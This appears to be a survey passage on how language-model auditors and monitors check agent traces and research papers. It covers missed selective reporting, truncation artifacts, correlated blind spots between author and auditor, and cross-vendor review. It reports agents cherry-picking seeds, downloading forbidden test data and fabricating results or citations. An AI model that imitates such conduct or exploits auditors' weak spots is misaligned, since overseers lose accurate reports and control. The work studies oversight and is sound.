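*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) measured 148 traces from agents that either answered questions by searching the web or repaired software bugs. Counted with GPT-4.1's tokenizer, the question-answering traces averaged 287,000 tokens, and the longest had 7.5 million. The repair traces averaged 617,000, and even the shortest had 120,000. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. The eight models tested had windows ranging from 200,000 tokens to a million or more, and three of them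 could not process the repair traces.

Some of this length is repetition, because a trace may store the whole conversation so far with every call to the model. If an agent takes 100 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens, the final conversation has 100,000 tokens, but a file that stores the conversation again at every step has 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed the duplicated messages from the same traces because many of the raw files were too long for their model auditors.

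Neither kind of trace comes from scientific experiments, but research runs are long too. Mitchener and colleagues report an average of 42,000 lines of code per run, which is about 420,000 tokens at ten tokens a line, not counting the output. Queen and colleagues measure their agent's projects in queries, most of which are separate sessions where a coding agent writes and runs programs. Building a classifier for variable stars took 38 queries, and a study of home insurance took 160. In a study of galaxies, the agent trained 190 model configurations over 16 rounds.

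A record that fits in the context window can still be too long to read well. Deshpande and colleagues found that models from early 2025 located errors less accurately in longer traces, with a rank correlation of −0.51 between length and accuracy (−1 would mean accuracy always falls as length rises). Length may not be the whole cause, because longer traces may also contain harder errors. Newer models probably cope with more text, but in tests from 2026, auditors still missed evidence spread across a record.

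### Forty runs in the log, three in the paper

The length of a record matters most when auditors are trying to detect selective reporting, because the evidence is spread over many runs. It matters least for flaws contained in a single passage, such as most leaky data splits.

Suppose a model reads any given passage correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will find 90% of the flaws that are visible in one passage and 81% of those that require reading two, such as a switch from the planned metric to a more flattering one. If it has to list 40 runs, each recorded in a separate passage, it will get the whole list right only about 1.5% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, but the more passages a flaw involves, the more chances the model has to misread one.

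A paper might report 84.4% accuracy for a new method, averaged over three seeds, and 83% for the baseline, while its log contains 40 runs of the new method that differ only in their seeds. Those 40 runs have a mean accuracy of 83%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The best three of 40 such runs will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations, or 1.4 points, above the mean, so the whole improvement comes from choosing the best runs.

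An auditor that searches the log for the three reported scores will find all of them, under the right method and metric. Rerunning those three seeds will reproduce them. To expose the problem, the auditor has to do something else:

1. List every run in the record with its seed, settings, data and score.
2. Set aside crashes, short trials and runs that belong to other experiments.
3. Compare the remaining runs with those in the paper, and recompute the average.

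An ordinary script can list most of the runs, for example by collecting every results file and every line that marks the start of training. A model is more useful for sorting the runs, because an agent may have named them inconsistently or explained only in a message why it abandoned one.

The auditor's list of runs doesn't have to be complete. If it includes the three reported runs and a random 17 of the other 37, the average of those 20 will be about 83.1%, which is close enough to show that the improvement isn't real. Missing runs are a bigger problem when they are all in the same part of the log. If the other 37 runs are in the middle of a long log and the auditor's software cuts that part out, the auditor will see only the three reported runs, and the improvement will look real.

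The results of Deshpande and colleagues fit this account. Only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above zero on context handling failures, where an agent loses track of earlier information or instructions. The models did better on invented statements, which an auditor can often recognize from a single passage. Some error types had very few examples, though, so the scores for individual types are uncertain.

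### Finding the step that went wrong

Several groups have tested whether models can locate errors in traces, mostly from general agent work. For *TRAIL*, four annotators marked 841 errors, and the models had to give the type and location of each. The best model, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18% of the errors in the question-answering traces and 5% in the repair traces. On location alone, it scored 55% on question answering and 24% on repair. About 42% of the marked errors were formatting mistakes or failures to follow instructions, and many of these would not affect a scientific result.

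Jia and colleagues divided the work among specialized judges, all using Claude Sonnet 4. For example, one judge checks whether the agent followed its plan, another checks each tool call, and a third checks whether each step is consistent with what came before. On 59 question-answering traces held back for testing, the judges together identified 267 of the 281 marked errors (95%) and located 241 (86%). A single general judge identified at most 154 (55%) and located 138 (49%).

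Narrower questions probably helped, but a group of judges also reads each trace more times than a single judge does. The percentages cover only errors that annotators had marked, so they don't measure how often the judges flagged sound steps.

For a harder task, *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 126 failed runs by teams of agents on general tasks. People had labeled the decisive mistake in each run. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive mistake as the earliest step where correcting a single action would have turned the failure into a success.

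Zhao and colleagues gave eleven models the whole trace of each run and asked them to name the decisive step. The best eight named it correctly in 33% to 45% of runs, and GPT-5.5 scored highest. In separate measurements, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored 45% to 50%.

Length can't explain most of these misses. Random guessing was right 11.9% of the time, which suggests that a typical run had only about eight steps. Zhao and colleagues cut each step to 1,500 characters, so eight steps would total at most 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens. The cuts may have removed some of the evidence. The labels are also partly a matter of judgment, and Xia and colleagues note that annotators often disagree about them.

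An auditor that names the wrong step may still be right that a run failed, but this test can't measure that because all 126 runs had failed. When such an auditor names one faulty step, a person should check the steps around it before repairing anything.

Zhao and colleagues compared having the model read the whole trace at once with other methods, including binary search, where the model repeatedly decides which half of the trace contains the mistake. The other methods rarely did better. Binary search would also be a poor way to find selective reporting, because neither half of the log contains the flaw by itself.

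Xia and colleagues have one model propose a step, and several others reread the trace with that proposal and vote, with each vote weighted by the model's stated confidence. They found that both the original proposal and the vote were inaccurate as final answers, so they also use the feedback to train the first model further. Their traces, too, came from general multi-agent work.

### Credit for faults that the judge could not see

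When software shortens a trace to make it fit, an auditor can appear to detect faults in the part it never received. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled each request correctly, and a program then made faulty copies by changing one step in each. The test used 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types.

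One judge, a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, was given only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the fault types, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible, left the reply unchanged. The judge had no way to detect these faults, but it flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type.

The judge also flagged many clean runs, 33% overall and as many as 76% in one kind of request. Mohammadi corrects for this by matching each faulty run with the clean run it came from, then subtracting the judge's flag rate on the clean runs from its rate on the faulty ones. The difference was zero for faults that don't change the reply.

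Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from recall can overstate a judge's skill. Suppose a judge flags 70% of cases about expired refund periods and 10% of ordinary refunds, whatever the agent did. If half the clean runs are of each kind, its false-alarm rate is 40%. Its recall will be 70% on a fault that occurs only in cases about expired periods, so it will seem to have 30 points of skill. It has none when compared with the matching clean runs, because it flags 70% of those too. Over all of Mohammadi's faults, subtracting the overall rate gives 28 points and matching gives 16.

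The table compares this judge with the same model given every step and told to check each one. A "wrong outcome" means the case ended with the wrong refund or without a required referral to a person. Differences are in percentage points.

| Fault | Flagged, reply only | Difference from clean runs | Flagged, every step | Difference from clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply unchanged, right outcome | 43% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
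| Reply unchanged, wrong outcome | 73% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Invented promise in the reply, right outcome | 50% | 16 | 18% | 18 |
| Agent stops early, wrong outcome | 100% | 66 | 96% | 96 |

When the judge could read every step, it caught all 200 faults that weren't visible in the reply and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. But 100 clean runs are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is very low, and it could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if one run in twenty were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

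Both the evidence and the instruction given to the judge affected the results. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only about the reply, the difference on the hidden faults fell from 100 points to 69. The judge that checked each step also missed most of the invented promises, even though they were in the text it received.

The percentages probably don't carry over to research, because the model is small and the cases are simple. Even a newer version of the software that ran the model lowered its apparent recall on the hidden faults to between 20% and 26%. But experimenters who plant flaws in research projects could use the same comparison by auditing each altered project and its original, with both records shortened in the same way. If the shortening removed the flaw, the two flag rates should be about equal, however high the apparent recall.

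A trace's length can also reveal whether the run failed. In one collection of coding runs, Zhao and colleagues found that failed runs tended to be shorter. A statistical model given only the size of the first quarter of each run rated a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one 79% of the time. An auditor tested on such runs should beat that figure before anyone concludes that it understood the trace.

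### Splitting, summarizing, searching and indexing

An auditor can split a long record, have a model read each part, and merge the answers. A trace of 600,000 tokens makes 20 parts of 30,000. If the model has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on each sound part, and the chances are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 64% of sound traces. It may also miss selective reporting, because each part of a trace with 40 runs contains only two or three of them and looks normal.

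Splitting is more useful if the model extracts facts from each part and leaves the verdict until later. For the 40 runs, the model would produce a table of seeds, settings and scores from each part. Code could merge the tables and remove duplicates, and the auditor would then compare one short table with the paper. This still depends on extracting the right facts, so somebody has to decide beforehand which flaws to look for.

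A summary of a long record leaves things out, and crashed or abandoned runs are obvious things to omit. A summary written by the research agent may also repeat the error the auditor is looking for. An auditor can use a summary to decide where to look, but should confirm anything important in the original files.

An auditor that can search the files doesn't need to read most of them. Searching works well when the auditor knows what to look for, such as the name of the test file in a training script. It works less well for a missing baseline or an omitted warning, because there may be no obvious word to search for. Even then, the auditor can use code to list what the files contain and compare the list with what they should contain.

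Queen and colleagues' agent, DiscoveryAgent, indexes the record as it works, which makes searching easier. For each query, it saves the report, the code, and a checkpoint of the agents' conversations and intermediate results. It also labels code changes with the round and query. An auditor can therefore trace a claim in the final report to the round and query behind it.

The index might not list all 40 runs in the example. In the galaxy study, the agent could make at most 170 queries but trained 190 configurations, so some queries must have covered more than one configuration. An auditor would have to open those queries to count the runs.

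### Altered claims in the reports of three agents

Queen and colleagues tested auditors on real traces of scientific work by three agents that had built classifiers for variable stars: DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a general coding agent repeatedly prompted to continue. They took 50 claims from each agent's final report and made five test sets from them, altering a different selection of 25 claims in each. Some alterations changed a number or sample size. Others exaggerated an effect, described a validation that never happened or removed a stated limitation.

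The main auditor was GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same tools and settings for all three agents. It labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a flag. Queen and colleagues scored the flags with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 1 if the auditor flags every altered claim and no others. An auditor that flags 24 of the 25 altered claims and also flags one sound claim has 96% precision and 96% recall, so its F1 is 0.96. Flagging all 50 claims gives 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.67.

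On DiscoveryAgent's traces, the auditor's F1 was 0.965. Scores were lower on the other two agents' traces, and lower still when the smaller models GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna did the auditing. Without any trace, GPT-5.6 Sol's F1 was 0.268 on DiscoveryAgent's reports, 0.135 on Kosmos's and 0.315 on the coding agent's. All three are below the 0.67 from flagging every claim, probably because the auditor left many claims unflagged when it had nothing to check them against.

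The errors that the auditors missed show how the organization of a record can matter:

- A Kosmos report claimed 58.7% coverage in one band of light when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the summary of the dataset pointed to another file that contained the number.
- Another altered Kosmos claim reduced the rate at which the classifier confused two rare classes from 43% to 34%. Five of nine audits caught it. The correct value was in the output of a notebook and not in the main results table.
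- The coding agent's trace had several summaries that mixed scores from different versions of the model. Seven of nine audits caught an inflated score there.
- All three audits missed the removal of a warning that the coding agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence was scattered over separate experiments.

The missed warning is the closest of these cases to selective reporting, since the auditor had to notice that something was absent. Most of the test was easier because the auditor received a list of 50 claims and could look up each one. An auditor of a real paper also has to think of what the paper should have mentioned.

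The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checkpoints, because the three agents did different work and their traces differed in content as well as organization. Queen and colleagues had other models rate the difficulty of the altered claims, and DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after they adjusted for those ratings. A more direct test would give auditors the same trace with and without its index. The test also used alterations only in the reports, so it didn't measure whether auditors catch errors in the trace itself.

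Queen and colleagues also found that human reviewers caught more planted errors when they could question an auditor attached to the checkpoints. In one project, the checkpoints helped with an error that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent was building a model to predict the effects of mutations in proteins, and it had used saved predictions from an earlier step. An auditor traced these to a download of the held-out test data, which the agent had been told to avoid, and identified the round in which the download happened. The researchers went back to the checkpoint at the end of round 5, blocked access to the known sources of the test data, and reran the project from round 6.

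## Whether auditor and author miss the same errors

An auditor with all the evidence it needs can still misread it the same way the research agent did. If a model averages accuracy over batches of unequal size because that code appeared many times in its training data, an auditor trained on much the same data may miss the error. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) supports part of this explanation. Code models trained on a bug were much more likely to reproduce it and to prefer it to the corrected version, while training on the correction helped only weakly.

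Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of errors that two checkers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If the two checkers' misses are independent, the probability that both miss an error is the product of their miss rates. If the misses are correlated, their covariance is added to that product. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. If each checker misses 30% of errors, independence gives 9%. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.21, or 10.5 percentage points, for a total of 19.5%. With a correlation of 1, both miss the same 30%, and the second checker catches nothing the first missed.

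A research agent presumably fixes the errors it notices, so the errors left in its finished work are the ones it missed. If the agent and the auditor each miss 30% of all errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, then 19.5% of all errors are missed by both. The auditor therefore misses 19.5/30, or 65%, of the errors left in the finished work. It catches only 35% of them, even though it catches 70% of errors in general. This is another reason why planted flaws can overstate recall, since they may not be the kind that the agent itself overlooks.

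Two models' misses can be correlated even if the models don't share a blind spot, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each auditor misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 50%. Even if the misses are independent within each half, the two auditors will miss the same 13% of all errors, and their misses will have a correlation of 0.19. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites the Knight–Leveson experiment, which found a similar pattern in people: programs they had written independently from one specification still often failed together.

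### How much models' errors overlap

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For equally accurate models, κ equals the ρ in the formula above. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

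"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. In a second experiment, nine models judged free-text answers without seeing the correct ones, and gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

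*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average rate was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, regardless of company.

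These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they aren't values of ρ. They are relevant to an auditor that works out the answer itself, because it will confirm the research agent's result if it reaches the same wrong number, but will at least raise a flag if it reaches a different wrong number. Both studies used older models and multiple-choice questions, where models that have little else in common can pick the same plausible wrong option.

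The evidence from code also shows overlapping errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* tested 48 programs that agents had written to one specification and counted 429 cases of programs failing together, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. A few kinds of bug accounted for most of these cases and recurred across programming languages and agents. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) cautions that overlap alone can't show whether failures have the same root cause, so its method includes inspecting the faults by hand.

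*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) gave five models 150 code changes to review. All five found something in 55 of them, and none found anything in 19. If the models had succeeded and failed independently of one another, a set with 55 unanimous successes should have had practically no unanimous failures. However, difficulty could explain most of this overlap, because 100 of the changes were small ones with planted bugs and 50 were much larger changes from real projects, on which every model did far worse.

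### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model makes every time. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 15 more with some randomness. If all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, they called the error self-consistent. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors did not. Methods that look for disagreement between a model's own answers did no better than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors, which suggests that asking the same model to audit its work again would often fail too.

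An auditor may catch more errors if it is a different model from the author. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But Llama was also five times larger, so the overlap may have been low because it knew more.

Tan and colleagues' comparison of verifiers suggests that a verifier's size matters much more for detecting errors than its model family. They trained small classifiers on the internal states of a verifier model to detect errors by Qwen2.5-7B. They scored each classifier by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. The score was 0.825 using Qwen2.5-7B's own states, 0.869 using a much larger Qwen model's, and 0.874 using a similarly large Llama model's. The test used trivia and science questions, so the balance could be different for code.

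### Preference for a model's own work

A model might also be too lenient toward its own output. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) describes self-preference as a model rating its own text above other text that people consider equally good. The bias was stronger in models that were better at recognizing their own text.

Many early measurements of this bias did not account for differences in answer quality. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a model whose answers are always better than a much weaker model's is right to always prefer its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with verifiable answers and found that much of the preference was deserved. Harmful self-preference, where the judge favors its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on tasks the judge did badly. It became weaker when the judge wrote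 a long chain of reasoning first.

In an audit, self-preference matters when a model accepts its own wrong answer. The model may be biased toward its own work, but a judge that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong answer from anyone. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to show the judge the same mistake in another model's work.

### One author and several auditors

Dong compared auditors from the author model's vendor with one from another vendor. In both code studies, claude-haiku-4-5 wrote the code and gpt-5.6-terra was the other vendor's auditor. The auditor from the author's vendor was claude-sonnet-4-6, a stronger model, on general code and claude-haiku-4-5 itself on SciCode. The table gives the results after eight readings, in percent.

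| Programs and counting rule | Auditor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General code, BLOCKER only | gpt-5.6-terra | 30.0 | 16.0 | × 1.9 |
| General code, BLOCKER only | claude-sonnet-4-6 | 3.6 | 3.3 | × 1.1 |
| General code, any finding | gpt-5.6-terra | 34.5 | 19.3 | × 1.8 |
| General code, any finding | claude-sonnet-4-6 | 59.1 | 34.0 | × 1.7 |
| SciCode, whole problem as the task | gpt-5.6-terra | 87.7 | 68.7 | × 1.3 |
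| SciCode, whole problem as the task | claude-haiku-4-5 | 40.7 | 27.3 | × 1.5 |
| SciCode, step as the task | gpt-5.6-terra | 72.8 | 36.0 | × 2.0 |
| SciCode, step as the task | claude-haiku-4-5 | 25.9 | 18.0 | × 1.4 |

When Dong counted only BLOCKERs, the same-vendor auditor's recall on general code was 26.4 points lower than the cross-vendor auditor's, but it also raised far fewer false alarms. When Dong counted every finding, its recall was 24.6 points higher. This suggests that the same-vendor auditor noticed many of the defects but didn't rate them as BLOCKERs, unless many of its extra findings were about something else, which Dong didn't check. The lower recall is therefore not strong evidence that models from one vendor overlook the same errors.

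The two auditors also differed in how much their readings varied. Dong's system ran claude-sonnet-4-6 at temperature 0, which makes a model's answers nearly identical each time, but did not do so for gpt-5.6-terra. Seven more readings therefore raised recall by only 3.0 points for claude-sonnet-4-6, compared with 19.3 for gpt-5.6-terra. After one reading, the gap between the two auditors' recall was 10.1 points.

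On SciCode, where both auditors used their default sampling, claude-haiku-4-5 was auditing its own programs, and its recall was 46.9 points lower than gpt-5.6-terra's under either wording of the task. Its false-alarm rate was again lower too. However, gpt-5.6-terra caught 61.7% of the defects in a single reading of the step version, with a false-alarm rate of 19.8%, while claude-haiku-4-5 caught only 25.9% after eight readings, with a similar false-alarm rate of 18.0%. This rough comparison suggests that gpt-5.6-terra was the better auditor of these programs, but it doesn't explain why. Claude-haiku-4-5 is a small model and might have been just as poor at auditing another model's programs, which Dong did not test.

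Dong's counts also allow a direct estimate of the correlation. Of the 81 defective SciCode programs in the step version, gpt-5.6-terra missed 22 and claude-haiku-4-5 missed 60. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 16 of the same programs. Both missed 19, so ρ is about 0.17. With the whole problem as the task, both missed 7, compared with an expected 6. On general code, gpt-5.6-terra and claude-sonnet-4-6 both missed 74 of the 110 defects, exactly the number expected if their misses were independent.

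These correlations are well below 0.5, but they may be underestimates. At such high false-alarm rates, many flags on defective programs were probably accidental, and accidental flags pull the correlation toward zero. The samples are also small, and claude-sonnet-4-6 caught only four defects.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

Differences in strictness between vendors are large enough to produce a result like Dong's even if no model is especially bad at catching its own errors. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed 109 wrong programs by each of ten authors, each paired with a correct program by the same author for the same request. Four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 were much stricter, but they also rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

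For all ten reviewers, recall exceeded the false-alarm rate by at most 15 points. Replacing a lenient reviewer with a strict one could therefore raise recall by 40 points without making the reviews much better at distinguishing wrong programs from correct ones. In Dong's studies, the author and the same-vendor auditors were Claude models and the other vendor was OpenAI. With this pairing, a difference in strictness would be easiest to mistake for Claude models missing the same errors.

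*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) avoids the problem of having only one author. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote programs, and each reviewed both sets. The table shows how many failing programs the review fixed, how many working programs it broke, and the net change.

| Author | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 fixed, 3 broken (0) | 3 fixed, 13 broken (−10) |
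| Codex GPT-5.5 | 26 fixed, 5 broken (+21) | 21 fixed, 6 broken (+15) |

Claude did better than Codex on both sets of programs, and its lead was larger on the programs it had written. If models were especially bad at finding their own errors, that lead should have been smaller than its lead on Codex's programs. The two self-reviews gained 15 programs in total and the two cross-reviews gained 11. A difference of four programs could easily be chance, and the experiment measured repairs, which depend on more than finding the error. Still, the quality of the reviewer seems to have mattered more here than whether it had written the code.

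### Tasks with no settled answer

Auditors can also miss the same failing programs because the task never specified what the program should do. Suppose this is true of 40% of the programs that fail the hidden tests and no auditor flags them, while two auditors each miss 30% of the rest, independently of each other. Each auditor then misses 58% of all the failing programs and both miss 45.4%, so their misses have a correlation of 0.48. This correlation does not come from a weakness the auditors share, and a third vendor's model would miss the same 40%.

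This probably explains part of Dong's results, since two model raters had judged most of the jointly missed programs to have unsettled specifications. Dong then asked a third model to rate missed and caught programs, and it judged the specification unsettled for 63% of the missed ones and 43% of the caught ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but its interval runs from 1 to 38 points, and the rater gave the same answer for only 7 of the 11 programs it saw twice. On SciCode, the two original-style ratings agreed that 13 of the 19 steps missed by both auditors had the same problem.

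Auditors sometimes flagged programs even when the specification was unsettled. Across forty readings, six auditors flagged at least once 43 of the 68 programs that the first two raters had both put in this group. With that many readings, some flags would be accidental.

Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that using a second vendor's model makes errors less correlated but can't supply a missing specification. One of his planted bugs was in a function that estimates interest rates between two known points. The code used a straight line where bond markets use a logarithmic rule, and nothing in the file mentioned the rule. Claude reviewed the code five times, and each time it objected to an assumption about sorting but accepted the calculation. Stating the convention in one sentence would help every auditor.

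### Flaws that a model states but does not report

A model may also notice a flaw without flagging it. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 mechanics problems, each made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them about flaws.

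Three recent Claude models did not reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. In all 12, the model stated the flaw, and in 11 it corrected the problem, answered the new version and reported "solved". For example, in one problem the end of a beam had to lift by 3.49 mm, but a gauge reading showed it moving down. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the mechanics, set it aside and gave the answer for a lifted beam. A program that checks only the final status would count this reply as a failure to notice the flaw.

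Other models got the physics wrong. In 14 of the 30 problems, Claude Sonnet 5 made the check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the impossible gauge reading in its calculation without questioning it. Yang and Wang call the first kind of failure "misjudged" and the second "unexamined", and they call a third kind "noted". AI raters assigned these labels, and nobody has validated them by hand.

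The remedy depends on the kind of failure. If a model states the flaw but doesn't report it, a better report form may be enough. Yang and Wang retested four models after replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the defect and a reason. Three rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. The models were solving problems, not auditing, but an auditor that grades a real leak ADVISORY makes a similar mistake. Dong's results may include many such cases, since claude-sonnet-4-6 returned some finding on 59.1% of defective programs but a BLOCKER on only 3.6%.

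### When to use another vendor's model

The case for mixing vendors is reasonable, but weaker than Dong's 46.9 points suggest. Of the 60 defective SciCode programs that the author's own model missed, gpt-5.6-terra flagged 41. At its false-alarm rate of 36.0%, it would have flagged about 22 of them even if it couldn't tell defective programs from sound ones, so perhaps half of the 41 were real detections.

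Sometimes one model lacks a fact that another has. Zietsman planted a bug that swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude accepted the swapped values in all five readings and stated that they were the official rule. Codex also missed the bug all five times, but Gemini caught it every time. In another test, all four reviewers missed a bug that broke a rule for medical diagnosis codes, in all 20 readings. Zietsman chose a handful of obscure rules for these tests, so they show that reviewers can differ on a bug or all miss it, but not how often each happens.

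Adding auditors also adds false alarms. Dong's twenty pooled readings, by three models from two vendors, caught 48.2% of the defective programs but flagged 36.0% of the correct ones. gpt-5.6-terra alone, with the extra sentence in its rulebook, caught 60.9% of the defective programs at about the same false-alarm rate. So a team that can tolerate more false alarms may gain more from better instructions than from adding another vendor's model.

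The most sensible policy on this evidence is to choose the auditor that best separates flawed work from sound work, and to prefer a model from a different vendor than the author's when two are about equally good. CrossAudit's strict rule against using the author's vendor could force a team to use a worse auditor. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Claude's programs were significantly better without review than after review by Codex.

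### A crossed experiment

To test whether models have particular trouble finding their own errors, experimenters need several authors and several auditors, and every auditor must read every author's programs. The table shows two hypothetical sets of recall figures, all at the same false-alarm rate.

| Author | Auditor A, no special blindness | Auditor B, no special blindness | Auditor A, blind to own errors | Auditor B, blind to own errors |
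|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Model B | 45% | 65% | 65% | 45% |

If only model A wrote the programs, an experiment would show the same 20-point gap in both cases. Using both models as authors distinguishes the cases. In the first, B is the better auditor, and average recall is 57.5% whether or not the auditor wrote the program. In the second, average recall is 47.5% on an auditor's own programs and 67.5% on the other model's.

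Each auditor should give a probability that the program is defective instead of a verdict, so that the experimenters can equalize the false-alarm rates. For every pair of author and auditor, they can choose the cutoff that flags 10% of a set of sound programs, and measure recall on other programs. They should also report recall with one cutoff per auditor. If an auditor has lower recall on its own programs only with the single cutoff, it is too lenient toward them. If it has lower recall with both kinds of cutoff, it is worse at telling its own defective programs from its own sound ones.

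The other conditions, including the number of readings, the sampling settings and the software that runs the models, should be the same for every model. The software differed in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which ran its same-model reviews inside Claude Code, where another session transcribed the results, but reached the other vendors' models through an API or a different command-line tool.

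Experimenters should check beforehand that each specification determines the expected output, so that an ambiguous task isn't counted as an error that both author and auditor missed. They should also keep the full text of every audit and sort the missed errors by whether the auditor noted them, misjudged them or never examined them. Including two models from each vendor would show whether any weakness in auditing is limited to a model's own work or extends to work by the same vendor's other model.

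With two authors and two auditors, an experiment would need roughly 370 defective programs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop in recall on a model's own errors, assuming recall is around 60% and the auditors' misses are independent. Dong had 110 on general code and 81 on SciCode. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* had 1,090 wrong programs, ten authors and ten reviewers, so its data could already be used for a first test, comparing each reviewer's results on its own programs with those on everyone else's. Because the verdicts were only accept or reject, the comparison could not be made at equal false-alarm rates. The reviewers could also barely tell wrong programs from correct ones, so a drop might be hard to see.

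## Audits of real agent output, compared with human reviewers

Experimenters have to judge a model's audit of finished research by comparing its findings with those of people who have read the same files, because finished research comes with no hidden tests or list of planted flaws.

### What people found in 140 agent papers

In the study by Tang and colleagues, volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers. They had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw outputs, and look for eight kinds of problem. They recorded a formal integrity violation in 47 reviews (16.7%), covering 39 papers (27.9%).

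Many reviews described a problem without recording a violation. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the text of the reviews and found at least one of the eight kinds of problem in 124 of them (44.0%). The last column of the table shows how many reviews described the problem and also recorded a violation.

| Problem | Reviews describing it | Also recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor experimental design | 64 (22.7%) | 22 |
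| Contradictions within the paper | 37 (13.1%) | 19 |
| Faulty language or reasoning | 31 (11.0%) | 4 |
| Invented methods or baselines | 22 (7.8%) | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 (7.4%) | 16 |
| Invented citations | 16 (5.7%) | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 (2.5%) | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 (1.8%) | 1 |

The 7.4% for fabricated results is a share of reviews, not papers. No paper had more than three reviews, so the 21 reviews cover between 7 and 21 papers, or 5% to 15% of the 140. The review form defined this category as fabricated or unverifiable results, so it may include some numbers that were misattributed or that the agent computed but never saved. But these problems remained after the system's own writing agents checked the numbers against the source files.

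Tang and colleagues conclude that the audit reliably caught the gravest problems. Their evidence is that reviewers who described an invented method, citation or result usually recorded a violation too. This shows that reviewers took such problems seriously once they found them, but not how many they overlooked.

Reviewers recorded violations in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a paper the lowest rating, but in only 2.0% of those that gave a 6, the highest rating any paper received. Finding a fabricated result is a good reason to rate a paper low, but reviewers who like a paper may also search its files less carefully. The reviews also weren't purely human work, since reviewers disclosed using a language model for 74.5% of them, mostly to polish or summarize text.

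### A model judge for 135 submissions

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a model to check research agents' work in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own computational papers and listed the conditions each follow-up had to meet. For each follow-up, nine research agents received the original paper, its code and data, the proposed direction and the full list of conditions. Each agent wrote 15 follow-up papers and submitted them with the code and logs.

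The agents had no time limit. Whenever an agent stopped, the experimenters restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds or until it judged the submission complete.

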